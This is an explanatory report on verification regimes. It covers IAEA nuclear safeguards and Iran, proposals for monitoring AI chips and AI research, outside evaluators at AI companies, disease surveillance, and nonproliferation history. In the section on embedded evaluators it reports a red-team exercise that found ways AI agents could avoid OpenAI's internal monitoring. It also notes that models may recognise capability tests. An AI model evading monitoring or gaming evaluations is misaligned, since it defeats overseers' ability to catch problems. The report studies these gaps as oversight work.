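The fifth step, environmental sampling, is very sensitive, but its results can be hard to interpret. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which had not declared making any. Iran said the particles came from imported second-hand centrifuge parts. After two years of tests, the IAEA largely accepted this because many of the particles matched material from Pakistan.

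The last step is political. According to Acton, inspectors had enough evidence by November 2003 for the Board to find that Iran had broken its agreement in other ways. The Board waited until 2005 because some members feared that a finding would disrupt negotiations and give the United States a justification for military action.

### How much material could go missing

The IAEA builds its goals around the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the making of one bomb cannot be ruled out. It also sets a detection time, the longest that should pass between a diversion and its discovery. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the main figures:

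| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| The same materials in used fuel | About two used fuel assemblies from a common type of power reactor | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The deadlines roughly follow the time a government would need to turn each material into bomb parts. Some experts think the quantities are too high. The first American test device used only about 6 kilograms of plutonium, though a government building its first bomb would probably waste some in manufacture.

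A large reprocessing plant shows how hard these goals are to meet. Suppose it handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its operators measure the flow with an error of 1 per cent. Even if nobody takes any plutonium, the yearly accounts will be off by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 80 kilograms.

Inspectors have to decide how large a shortfall should raise an alarm. If they accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest years, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kilograms. But if someone takes exactly 132 kilograms, measurement errors will hide the loss half the time. For a 95 per cent chance of an alarm, the true loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger:

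(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg = 3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is about 33 significant quantities. If someone stole only one, the chance of an alarm would be about 6 per cent, hardly more than in a year with no theft. Inspectors could lower the threshold enough to detect a theft of that size 95 per cent of the time, but they would then raise a false alarm in 94 per cent of years with no theft.

The example is simplified but close to a published estimate for a real plant. In 1990 Marvin Miller of MIT calculated that an annual inventory at Japan's planned Rokkasho plant could reliably detect only losses above 246 kilograms. The IAEA's outside advisers had recommended a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting one significant quantity. The agency accepted that it couldn't achieve this and adopted a looser standard based on what its instruments could do. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA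 Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, criticise the agency for choosing a goal to suit its methods.

At a Japanese plant that made plutonium fuel, about 69 kilograms of material was unaccounted for by 1994. Most of it was probably powder stuck inside the equipment, but the instruments were too imprecise for the IAEA to rule out that enough for a bomb was missing. The operator refused to cut the equipment open until an American pressure group publicised the problem. The operator then spent $100 million cleaning and replacing equipment, and by late 1996 said that less than 10 kilograms was still unaccounted for.

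A pipe at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, nearly 24 significant quantities, and nobody noticed for eight months. Lyman points out that the operator had earlier described its near-real-time accounting as fully operational. The accountants, however, saw the first sign of the leak in March 2005, before the plant's safety staff did.

### What inspectors add to the accounts

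Inspectors can calculate the material balance more often. In the example, about 154 kilograms of plutonium pass through the plant each week, so a weekly balance could detect a sudden loss of about 5 kilograms. But Kuperman and colleagues write that a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week. Operators therefore have to estimate the material inside running equipment, which adds errors that this calculation leaves out.

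Frequent accounting is less useful against someone who steals slowly. A thief who took 8 kilograms over a year would remove about 150 grams a week, a tenth of the normal weekly error. If the weekly errors were independent, they would partly cancel out, and the smallest loss inspectors could detect over the year would be about 37 kilograms. If one badly calibrated instrument caused all the errors, the smallest detectable loss would still be 263 kilograms.

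Seals and cameras provide evidence that doesn't depend on weighing anything. Inspectors can seal a tank of plutonium solution, film the route by which used fuel enters the plant, and arrive at short notice. Suppose that the accounts have a 6 per cent chance of revealing a theft of one significant quantity and, purely for illustration, that the cameras and the seals each have a 50 per cent chance. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one reveals the theft is 1 − 0.94 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 77 per cent. Kuperman and colleagues stress that neither cameras nor seals can cover all of a plant's pipes, valves and pumps, and they want better accounting as well.

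Plant owners also have secrets to protect. In 2004 Brazil, which had no active weapons programme, hid parts of its enrichment plant at Resende behind walls and covers to keep inspectors from seeing its centrifuges. The two sides agreed on access later that year.

These weaknesses are worst at plants that handle plutonium in bulk, which only a few countries have. Most reactors hold their fuel in numbered assemblies that an inspector can count. Safeguards are therefore quite strong at a typical power station and much weaker at a large reprocessing plant, which is one reason to have few such plants.

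### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

All these methods work only if inspectors know where to look. In the 1980s the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found nothing missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on enrichment in other buildings there and at undeclared sites. One of its enrichment methods used large magnets to separate the isotopes, as the Manhattan Project had done at Oak Ridge. Most experts had thought this too inefficient for anyone to try again.

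After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq. That June, one team photographed a convoy of lorries carrying magnet equipment away from a site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The United States had supplied pictures from a reconnaissance satellite. Acton calls this the first publicly known case of the IAEA using intelligence.

The IAEA already had a legal right to look into undeclared activities but lacked the practical powers. Acton suggests that the governments that drafted the rules around 1970 believed that making fissile material took plants too large to hide. The agency began a programme to strengthen safeguards in 1993, according to an IAEA glossary, and its Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A government that adopts the protocol must declare much more, including work that involves no nuclear material,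 such as making centrifuge parts. It must also admit inspectors at short notice to places outside its declared plants.

Under the older agreements, the IAEA can usually conclude only that a country's declared material has stayed in peaceful use. With the Protocol in force, it may also reach the "broader conclusion" that the country has no undeclared material. It can then inspect the country's declared plants less often, which saves money. Kuperman and colleagues object that this relies on the agency being able to find every secret plant, and Acton considers small centrifuge plants the agency's hardest technical problem.

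Adoption is voluntary, and some governments resent the IAEA's wider use of information. Russia has argued that intelligence from a few Western countries could mislead inspectors and help to justify a war. The false American and British claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion made that argument more persuasive. The agency says it uses such information only when other sources support it.

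Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that detection tends to improve in bursts after a crisis like Iraq, while technologies that help conceal a weapons programme improve more steadily because companies develop them for other markets. Their index of the gap between the two starts well in the inspectors' favour but may reverse if AI advances quickly. They chose the starting values and do not offer the model as a forecast, but the model illustrates a weakness in waiting for the next failure before giving inspectors better tools.

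### What the IAEA covers, and what it has lost in Iran

The IAEA employs about 2,500 people, according to CNN, and roughly a third work on safeguards. In 2023 the safeguards department had 848 staff, a regular budget of €162 million and another €28 million in voluntary contributions, according to the IAEA. It covered 1,367 plants and other locations holding 235,939 "significant quantities" of nuclear material, each roughly the amount that could make one bomb, at a cost of about €800 per quantity that year. The department also maintained 1,376 cameras and bought 1,768 satellite images.

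The IAEA's regular budget pays for inspections, but new equipment and methods depend heavily on voluntary contributions from member states, according to the agency's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*. Governments can therefore slow improvements by not paying for them.

In 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applied safeguards in 190 states. Of the 182 with comprehensive safeguards agreements, 137 also had an Additional Protocol in force. For 75 of those 137, the IAEA reached the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

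Iran is now the most serious gap in monitoring. The IAEA last estimated Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms as of 13 June 2025, the day Israel began its strikes, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Iran had enriched it to as much as 60 per cent. At that level, the stockpile would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, though Iran would probably want to enrich it further before making a bomb.

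On 30 July 2025 the IAEA reminded Iran that the agency's detection goal for such material was one month and that a check was overdue (IAEA, 2025). By late November 2026 the check was about sixteen months overdue. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that inspectors returned to many undamaged sites in autumn 2025 but inspected only the Bushehr power station in the latest quarter.

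The IAEA is also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it in 2025 but has never let inspectors in, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect, according to state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). A government that has just been bombed has reason to fear that inspectors' findings could help its enemies choose targets. But a government hiding material for a bomb would give the same reason, and nobody can tell the two apart without inspections. The IAEA has asked Iran for "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

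### What a monitor could count for AI

Nuclear accounting works because uranium and plutonium do not disappear, so whatever enters a plant must still be there or have left in its products or waste. AI has no such substance, but a monitor could count several things that large-scale AI development needs.

| What to count | What it could show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Who could train a large model | Smuggled chips, and those sold before counting began |
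| Data centres | Where the chips are | Small or hidden sites |
| Electricity | Whether a large site is busy | The same power can train a model or serve customers |
| Training runs | How much computing a developer used, and how | Inspectors need access to the developer's systems |
| Research staff | Who could advance the frontier | AI may do more of the research, and watching people invades their privacy |

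*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global register of chips, with checks on buyers and on where the chips go after sale. An inspector could add a country's chip production and imports, subtract its exports and scrapped chips, and compare the result with the chips in its data centres. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so this would avoid the measurement errors of a nuclear reprocessing plant.

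Deciding how many missing chips should cause alarm is harder. A three-month training run at the California and New York threshold takes about 30,000 H100 chips, so that number would be a rough equivalent of a significant quantity if the aim were to prevent such runs. But a developer willing to wait a year would need only 7,500. Both numbers would fall as training methods improved.

Smugglers may have taken roughly 140,000 chips into China in 2024. If each matched an H100, together they could carry out four such runs at once. A register started today would therefore begin with a large number of chips unaccounted for.

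Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, suggest keeping the computing threshold current by testing new models on a broad set of tasks and lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score with less computing than before. Regulators would still need a wide margin for error because the tests are imprecise.

Electricity use is a useful check on large sites. Thirty thousand H100 chips and their servers draw roughly 40 megawatts. A power company would notice that load, and a satellite may be able to detect the heat it produces. A single server with eight of these chips draws about 10 kilowatts, as much as a few electric kettles. Monitors could probably find the large site, but they have no realistic way to find every eight-chip server.

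### Verifying limits on AI research

Small clusters matter because researchers use them to invent better training methods. If an agreement limited only large training runs, these methods would gradually make smaller runs just as dangerous. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026), of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore examines how governments could verify compliance with a ban on some kinds of research. The paper uses the 2025 draft treaty against premature superintelligence as its framework. It lists 28 verification mechanisms in four groups and leaves open which research to ban.

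The first group of measures is for finding secret projects. Governments could encourage whistleblowers by offering anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum for them and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Intelligence agencies could also watch known organisations for signs such as chip rentals or unusual hiring, and search for unknown ones. Scher expects AI research to be harder to find than past weapons programmes, because it needs relatively few chips and little else that is visible.

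Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could issue search warrants. The convention also lets a member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no government has ever done so. The remaining proposals are public orders from national leaders to obey the ban, lie detectors, and sting operations that offer researchers illegal work. Scher acknowledges that scientists have not shown lie detectors to be reliable, and would use them only to suggest where to look further.

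A second group covers organisations that have declared themselves, such as the leading AI companies.

| Mechanism | How it would work | Precedent or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted code review | An AI system screens all code and reports only possible violations | Someone could deceive the reviewer or bypass it |
| Resident auditors | Inspectors work full-time inside the company | American nuclear plants have had them since 1978 |
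| Monitoring software | Inspectors oversee programs that log activity on work computers | Common inside companies, but without outside inspectors |
| Checks on chip-design tools | The few suppliers restrict who uses their software | Relevant only if the ban covers chip research |
| Checks at chip factories | Manufacturers look for forbidden improvements in new designs | Also relevant only to chip research |
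| Joint attestations | Five or more employees from different divisions sign that no banned work is under way | Cheap, but ineffective against a skilled violator |
| Registration of research plans | Officials screen projects before they start | Nobody can reliably predict where research will lead |
| Review before publication | Officials check results before release | Resembles nuclear secrecy law, but conflicts with open computer science |
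| Training for researchers | Staff learn the rules and how to report violations | Supports other measures but verifies nothing |
| Records on request | Companies keep notes, code changes and chip logs for inspectors | Easier than resident auditors, but weaker evidence |
| Tests for unexplained progress | A sudden gain in ability suggests hidden research | Models may recognise the tests, and inspectors can't test a model they don't know about |
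| Controlled workplaces | High-risk researchers work in secure rooms without personal devices | Governments already do this for secret work |

The third group of methods applies to chips whose location inspectors know. Inspectors could review the code of large training runs for unfamiliar methods, which might reveal research done elsewhere in secret. They could scan what people ask AI systems to do, examine training data, or classify a chip's activity from signs such as its power use. They could also restrict chips to running approved models. Scher compares this restriction to the software locks on films and music, which have a poor record. Most of these methods still need a lot of technical work.

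The last three mechanisms are meant to keep dangerous tools from spreading. Governments could stop developers from building models able to automate AI research, perhaps by limiting code to 5 per cent of the training data and capping scores on research tests. They could also keep any such models that already exist from spreading, and protect today's algorithms and data from theft. Scher admits that nobody can yet reliably determine the upper limit of what a model can do, and that company security would probably not withstand a determined government.

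Secret data centres are the largest gap that Scher identifies. An earlier study by a colleague, Peter Barnett, found that about half the methods behind two leading models took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. A secret project could therefore do much of its early work unseen, though monitors would have a better chance of detecting the larger experiments needed to show that some important ideas work. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, few enough to watch, but watching them would stop being useful once AI systems did most of the research.

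Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, mainly because most people and investors obey the law, but calls this speculative. The remaining research could matter far more if a well-funded government programme were doing it than if a few hobbyists were.

Several of these measures would also be far more intrusive than nuclear safeguards. IAEA inspectors mainly track nuclear material, while the monitors Scher proposes would read researchers' code, search their homes and perhaps try to recruit them into fake conspiracies. Scher warns that a government could use these powers to repress people or suppress legitimate science. Whistleblower protection and resident auditors would be much harder to abuse in this way, and governments could introduce both without first agreeing on a ban.

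### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Two companies already have something like a resident auditor, though its job is to check safety rather than enforce a halt. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the government examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

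OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, and two groups that study the inner workings of AI models, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

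In an earlier exercise with such access, two researchers, from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to watch its internal AI agents. METR's report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), describes several ways an agent could have avoided the monitoring. When the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. An outsider with access only to the finished product would probably not have found that gap. OpenAI has since said that it monitors all reinforcement learning runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

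This is good evidence that evaluators can find mistakes a company is willing to correct, but much weaker evidence that they could find something the company wanted to hide. An agreed scope lets the company influence where they look, and six people can follow only part of the work at a large developer. Readers can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or removes an embarrassing finding. A delay is reasonable while engineers fix a security flaw, but could be dangerous if the public or another company needs the warning.

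The comparison with bank examiners also overstates the AI evaluators' authority. Examiners have a legal right to access and report to an agency that can give the bank orders, while AI evaluators have access only by agreement and cannot stop a training run. A government could fix much of this by making access a legal right and requiring evaluators to give a regulator the full report, including whatever the company removes from the public version. Similarly, the IAEA sends its detailed reports on countries to its Board in confidence, although journalists often obtain them.

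### Watching for new diseases

In engineered biology, monitors can count very little before something goes wrong, so governments depend more on detecting outbreaks early. Early detection can limit how many people a pathogen kills, but it can't prevent the pathogen's release.

Most disease surveillance depends on a sick patient seeing a doctor, the doctor suspecting something unusual, and a laboratory running the right test. A disease with mild or delayed symptoms can go undetected at all three steps. HIV spread for decades before American doctors described the first cases of AIDS in 1981.

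Routine sampling doesn't depend on anyone feeling ill. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has run a programme since 2021 that tests nasal swabs from volunteers arriving at airports and waste water from aircraft. Cities also test their sewage. Most of these tests look for known viruses, so they would miss a newly designed one. Metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, could find an unfamiliar pathogen, but it costs more, and analysts have to distinguish the threat from many harmless microbes.

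If 1 traveller in 1,000 carries a new virus, a programme has to test about 3,000 people for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one carrier. It has to test about 30,000 for the same chance when only 1 in 10,000 is infected. If infections double every three days, the larger number of tests gives about ten days' more warning. Ten days could matter a great deal in a fast epidemic, but a government would also have to pay for the tests in all the years without one.

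Detection also has to lead to a report. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency. Public health experts have proposed a broader target, 7-1-7, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one to notify the authorities and seven to complete the first response. In a 2023 study of 41 outbreaks in five countries, Bochner and colleagues found that only about a quarter met all three deadlines.

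Governments also have a reason to stay silent. In November 2021 South African scientists quickly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days many countries banned flights from southern Africa. The bans may have delayed the variant's spread slightly, but other governments also saw that an early warning can harm the country that gives it. Compensation, or a promise of vaccines and supplies, would make honest reporting more attractive.

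### A checklist for designing a monitor

A government that wants to monitor a new technology has to settle four questions before it buys any equipment.

| Question | Nuclear material | Frontier AI | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is counted? | Plutonium and uranium, in significant quantities | Chips and training runs, with a threshold that someone keeps up to date | Infections, and genetic traces in samples |
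| By whom? | Operators, with IAEA inspectors checking their figures | Mostly developers, with invited evaluators at some | Doctors, laboratories and health agencies |
| How fast? | One month to one year | No agreed goal; before a training run ends | Days |
| Who acts on an alarm? | The IAEA's Board, then the Security Council | Unclear outside national law | National health authorities, advised by the World Health Organization |

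The third and fourth questions have to be answered together, because an alarm is useful only if someone can respond before the harm is done. Suppose a banned training run takes three months. Monitors notice it after one month, inspectors need two more weeks to get in, and officials need another month to order a halt. The order arrives two weeks before the run ends. A developer with twice as many chips would finish in six weeks, just as the inspectors arrived. To stop that run in time, officials would need the authority to cut off the chips first and investigate afterwards, with quick compensation if the alarm proved false.

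Designers should also test the whole chain by triggering it on purpose. A government could move a few hundred registered chips without telling the monitors, or send a laboratory a harmless sample that resembles a new virus, and record how long someone with authority takes to respond. The researchers who ordered disguised influenza fragments from DNA companies ran this kind of test and found the weakness before an attacker used it.

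## Bringing other states in and enforcing the terms

A government can send police to stop a violation at home, but not in another country. To get other states to comply, it has to offer them something, threaten them, or persuade them to hand the dangerous work to a shared body. In 1946 American officials began by trying to create such a body.

### The plan for international control

In December 1945 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a UN commission on atomic energy. Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, led a committee to draft an American position. Robert Oppenheimer was the committee's main technical adviser. Zaidi and Dafoe call the resulting Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 the most detailed American plan of the period.

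Oppenheimer's group proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant able to make bomb material, rather than relying on inspection alone. National governments could still operate power stations on fuel from the Authority. Inspectors would have a much easier job, because any enrichment plant outside the Authority would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The Authority would also do its own weapons research. The group feared that an agency that only enforced rules would know too little to recognise a new threat, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history from the Los Alamos laboratory.

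The group also planned for the scheme's collapse. The Authority would spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no government would gain a decisive lead if each seized the plants on its own soil. Part of the plan relied on the group's mistaken belief that the Authority could "denature" reactor fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him. Baruch changed the plan to return mining and refining to private companies. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and wanted to bar permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing it. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium before the United States gave up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining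 advantages, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue.

Much of the argument was about the veto, though the veto hardly mattered. Acheson and Wallace both saw that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council's rules.

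Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered within days with a plan that reversed the order of the American one. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. UN committees would then oversee the agreement, with the veto intact, and each country would punish violators under its own law. Historians think Moscow expected a refusal. In December the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

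### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined", meaning that removing any one of its causes would not have prevented it. Any agreement had to end the American nuclear monopoly in stages. At each stage one side would have given up more than it had received, and the two sides disagreed about what each concession was worth. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb Soviet plants, and Stalin opposed letting foreign inspectors in at all.

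Neither government wanted an agreement enough to overcome this. Many American leaders saw the bomb as a counterweight to the much larger Soviet army. They also expected to stay ahead for years, and a joke in Washington held that nobody needed to fear a Soviet suitcase bomb because the Russians had not yet mastered the suitcase. Stalin committed himself to building a bomb after Hiroshima, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

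Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan. They can imagine it succeeding only if history had been very different, for example if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945 or the two sides had had equal forces. They admit that historians have written much less about the Soviet side, so their judgement of Stalin is less secure than their judgement of Washington. Oppenheimer later called Baruch's plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". A fairer offer would have been worth making, but Stalin would probably have refused that too.

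### The bargain that held

President Eisenhower asked for much less in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. The United States would share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons, and disarmament became a distant aim. The IAEA, founded four years later, is a weaker version of the Authority that Acheson and Lilienthal wanted, because it inspects plants but doesn't own them. According to Summerscales, prospectors had by then found so much uranium that nobody could have controlled all the mines.

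The NPT of 1968 made this exchange binding. Under it, only the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

| Article | Who it binds | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Not to hand over nuclear weapons or help others make them |
| II | All other parties | Not to make or acquire them |
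| III | All other parties | To accept IAEA safeguards |
| IV | Everyone | A right to peaceful nuclear technology, and a duty to help share it |
| VI | Everyone | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament |
| X | Everyone | A right to leave with three months' notice |

The treaty is openly unequal, yet nearly every country has joined. Newer research shows that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and not for noble reasons. A 2015 forum from H-Diplo/ISSF, a network of historians and political scientists, finds too simple the usual account that states without nuclear weapons agreed to forgo them in return for technology and a promise of disarmament.

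Outside the treaty, the United States also promised to defend allies such as West Germany, Japan and South Korea, if necessary with nuclear weapons, so they had less need of their own. Countries also gained from their neighbours' restraint. Argentina and Brazil had both worked on enrichment in secret while suspecting each other. In 1991 they founded a joint agency to inspect each other's plants, and both joined the NPT later in the decade.

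### Whether sharing the technology backfired

Summerscales lists France, India and Pakistan as countries that received help with peaceful nuclear programs and later built bombs. The list can't show that the help led them to build bombs, because they might have done so without it.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, examined more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, made both more likely. Fuhrmann concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

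Four critics replied in the same journal in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). In separate research, Kroenig had traced the danger more narrowly to help with enrichment technology, reprocessing technology and bomb designs. Cooperation agreements could also be a result of wanting weapons rather than a cause, since a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to sign them.

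In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) examined whether countries with a nuclear power station built or under construction seek nuclear weapons more often than others. The data cover 1954 to 2000, with one observation per country per year. The programme counts below are calculated from Miller's percentages.

| Country's situation that year | Observations | Weapons programmes begun | Chance per year |
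|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| One operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

Countries with a working power reactor started weapons programmes slightly less often than countries without one. Counting reactors under construction reverses the result, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Miller also ran nine statistical models, most of which allowed for other influences such as wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances. In seven, the estimated effect of a power programme was to make a weapons programme less likely. Miller could not distinguish the effect from zero in any of the nine, and industrial capacity mattered far more.

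Miller acknowledges that fifteen programmes are very few to draw conclusions from. Excluding only Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons work began, cuts the simplest estimate by about a quarter. The study is good evidence against a very large effect, but it could easily miss a moderate one.

Miller argues that a nuclear power programme makes a bomb technically easier but politically harder to build, because foreign suppliers and inspectors see more of what the country is doing and the country has more to lose if suppliers cut it off. Only 12 countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, while 31 had working power programmes. A government that wants to hide a weapons programme may do better without a power programme. In 1983 the CIA could not identify a weapons programme in Iraq and thought Iraq would need a large foreign reactor to get a bomb. Iraq turned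 to uranium enrichment instead, and its work went largely unnoticed.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed an agreement on nuclear power but never started building a station. Miller leaves out research reactors, and India got the plutonium for its 1974 test from one. Both could be right if training and research reactors make a bomb easier to build, while power stations that run on imported fuel give a country more to lose by trying. That would support the policy suppliers eventually adopted, which was to sell reactors and fuel but be very reluctant to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants.

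### Sanctions

Dependence on imports also makes a country vulnerable to sanctions. Miller (2014) found in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that American sanctions have deterred countries from starting weapons programmes since the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat credible. They have failed to stop programmes already under way. Governments that depend on American trade or protection do not start because they expect to be punished, so those that do are mostly isolated regimes with little to lose.

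Counting only the sanctions that are imposed makes sanctions look less effective than they are. Suppose ten governments consider building a bomb. Eight depend on the United States and drop the idea because of the threat of sanctions, while two isolated ones carry on and don't give in when sanctioned. The count would show no successes in two attempts, although the threat worked in eight cases out of ten.

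South Korea, one of Miller's cases, began a weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing troops, and planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials threatened its nuclear power loans and the wider alliance, and South Korea gave up the plant in 1976. In an ISSF roundtable on Miller's later book, the political scientist Julia MacDonald found the case for sanctions convincing. But deterred programmes leave little evidence, and the NPT was gaining members in the same years, so nobody can say exactly how much of the decline was due to sanctions and how much to the treaty.

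Sanctions also depend on states choosing to impose them. Kaplow (2015), in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, points out that security treaties often have no formal means of enforcement, which leaves punishment to individual states. In the 1980s the United States waived its own sanctions on Pakistan because it wanted Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

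A threat also needs a promise that the target can avoid the penalty by complying. Miller argues in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) that the United States has repeatedly broken this promise. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after 1991, but sanctions stayed in place and the United States invaded in 2003. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and NATO helped overthrow its government in 2011. The United States left the 2015 agreement with Iran while Iran was complying. Miller recommends involving Congress in future deals, so that the next president is less likely to abandon them, and lifting sanctions faster for countries that comply.

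### Sabotage and military strikes

Between 1945 and 1949, several American generals favoured a preventive war to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell urged the United States to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe list the practical obstacles: the United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947, it didn't know where many of the Soviet plants were, and a strike would probably have led to a Soviet invasion of Western Europe.

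Later attacks were smaller and had mixed results. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq moved to secret enrichment. According to Miller, Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War ended the programme. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria did not rebuild it. The Stuxnet computer virus wrecked perhaps 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them.

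Iran is now the largest test of using force to enforce nuclear limits. It kept its uranium below 4 per cent enrichment under the 2015 agreement, but enriched to as much as 60 per cent after the United States withdrew. Reuters reported that inspectors had planned to visit Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025. Israel started bombing Iran that day, and the United States soon joined in.

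The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working, according to Murphy (2026), *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*. The attackers argued that Iran was getting too close to a bomb. The IAEA, which until then had access to every declared site, said it had no credible sign of a coordinated weapons programme. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further attacks on nuclear sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

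In June the United States and Iran reached an initial deal to end their war. Under the draft, Iran would have at least diluted its enriched uranium, and the United States would have waived sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). But the war continued, and in October Vice President JD Vance was still demanding a "meaningful" cut in Iran's enrichment capacity as a condition of peace. Iran's security chief has since repeated that the uranium will not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

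Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites experts who say that Iran's enriched uranium matters more than the buildings, and that Iran may still have it. Making 30 kilograms of 90 per cent enriched uranium from 60 per cent material takes about 67 separative work units if the waste is left at 20 per cent uranium-235. That is roughly 1 per cent of the work needed from natural uranium. In principle, 270 basic centrifuges could do it in three months, and they would fit in an ordinary industrial building.

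The strikes therefore left Iran with a smaller nuclear programme that inspectors can no longer see. If Iran had already decided to build a bomb, that may have been worth it, because the bombing destroyed most of its capacity. If it hadn't, the attacks gave it a stronger reason to build one and a better chance of hiding the work. The public evidence doesn't show whether Iran had decided. But the loss of monitoring is certain, and a government considering a strike should take it into account.

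### How much the treaty explains

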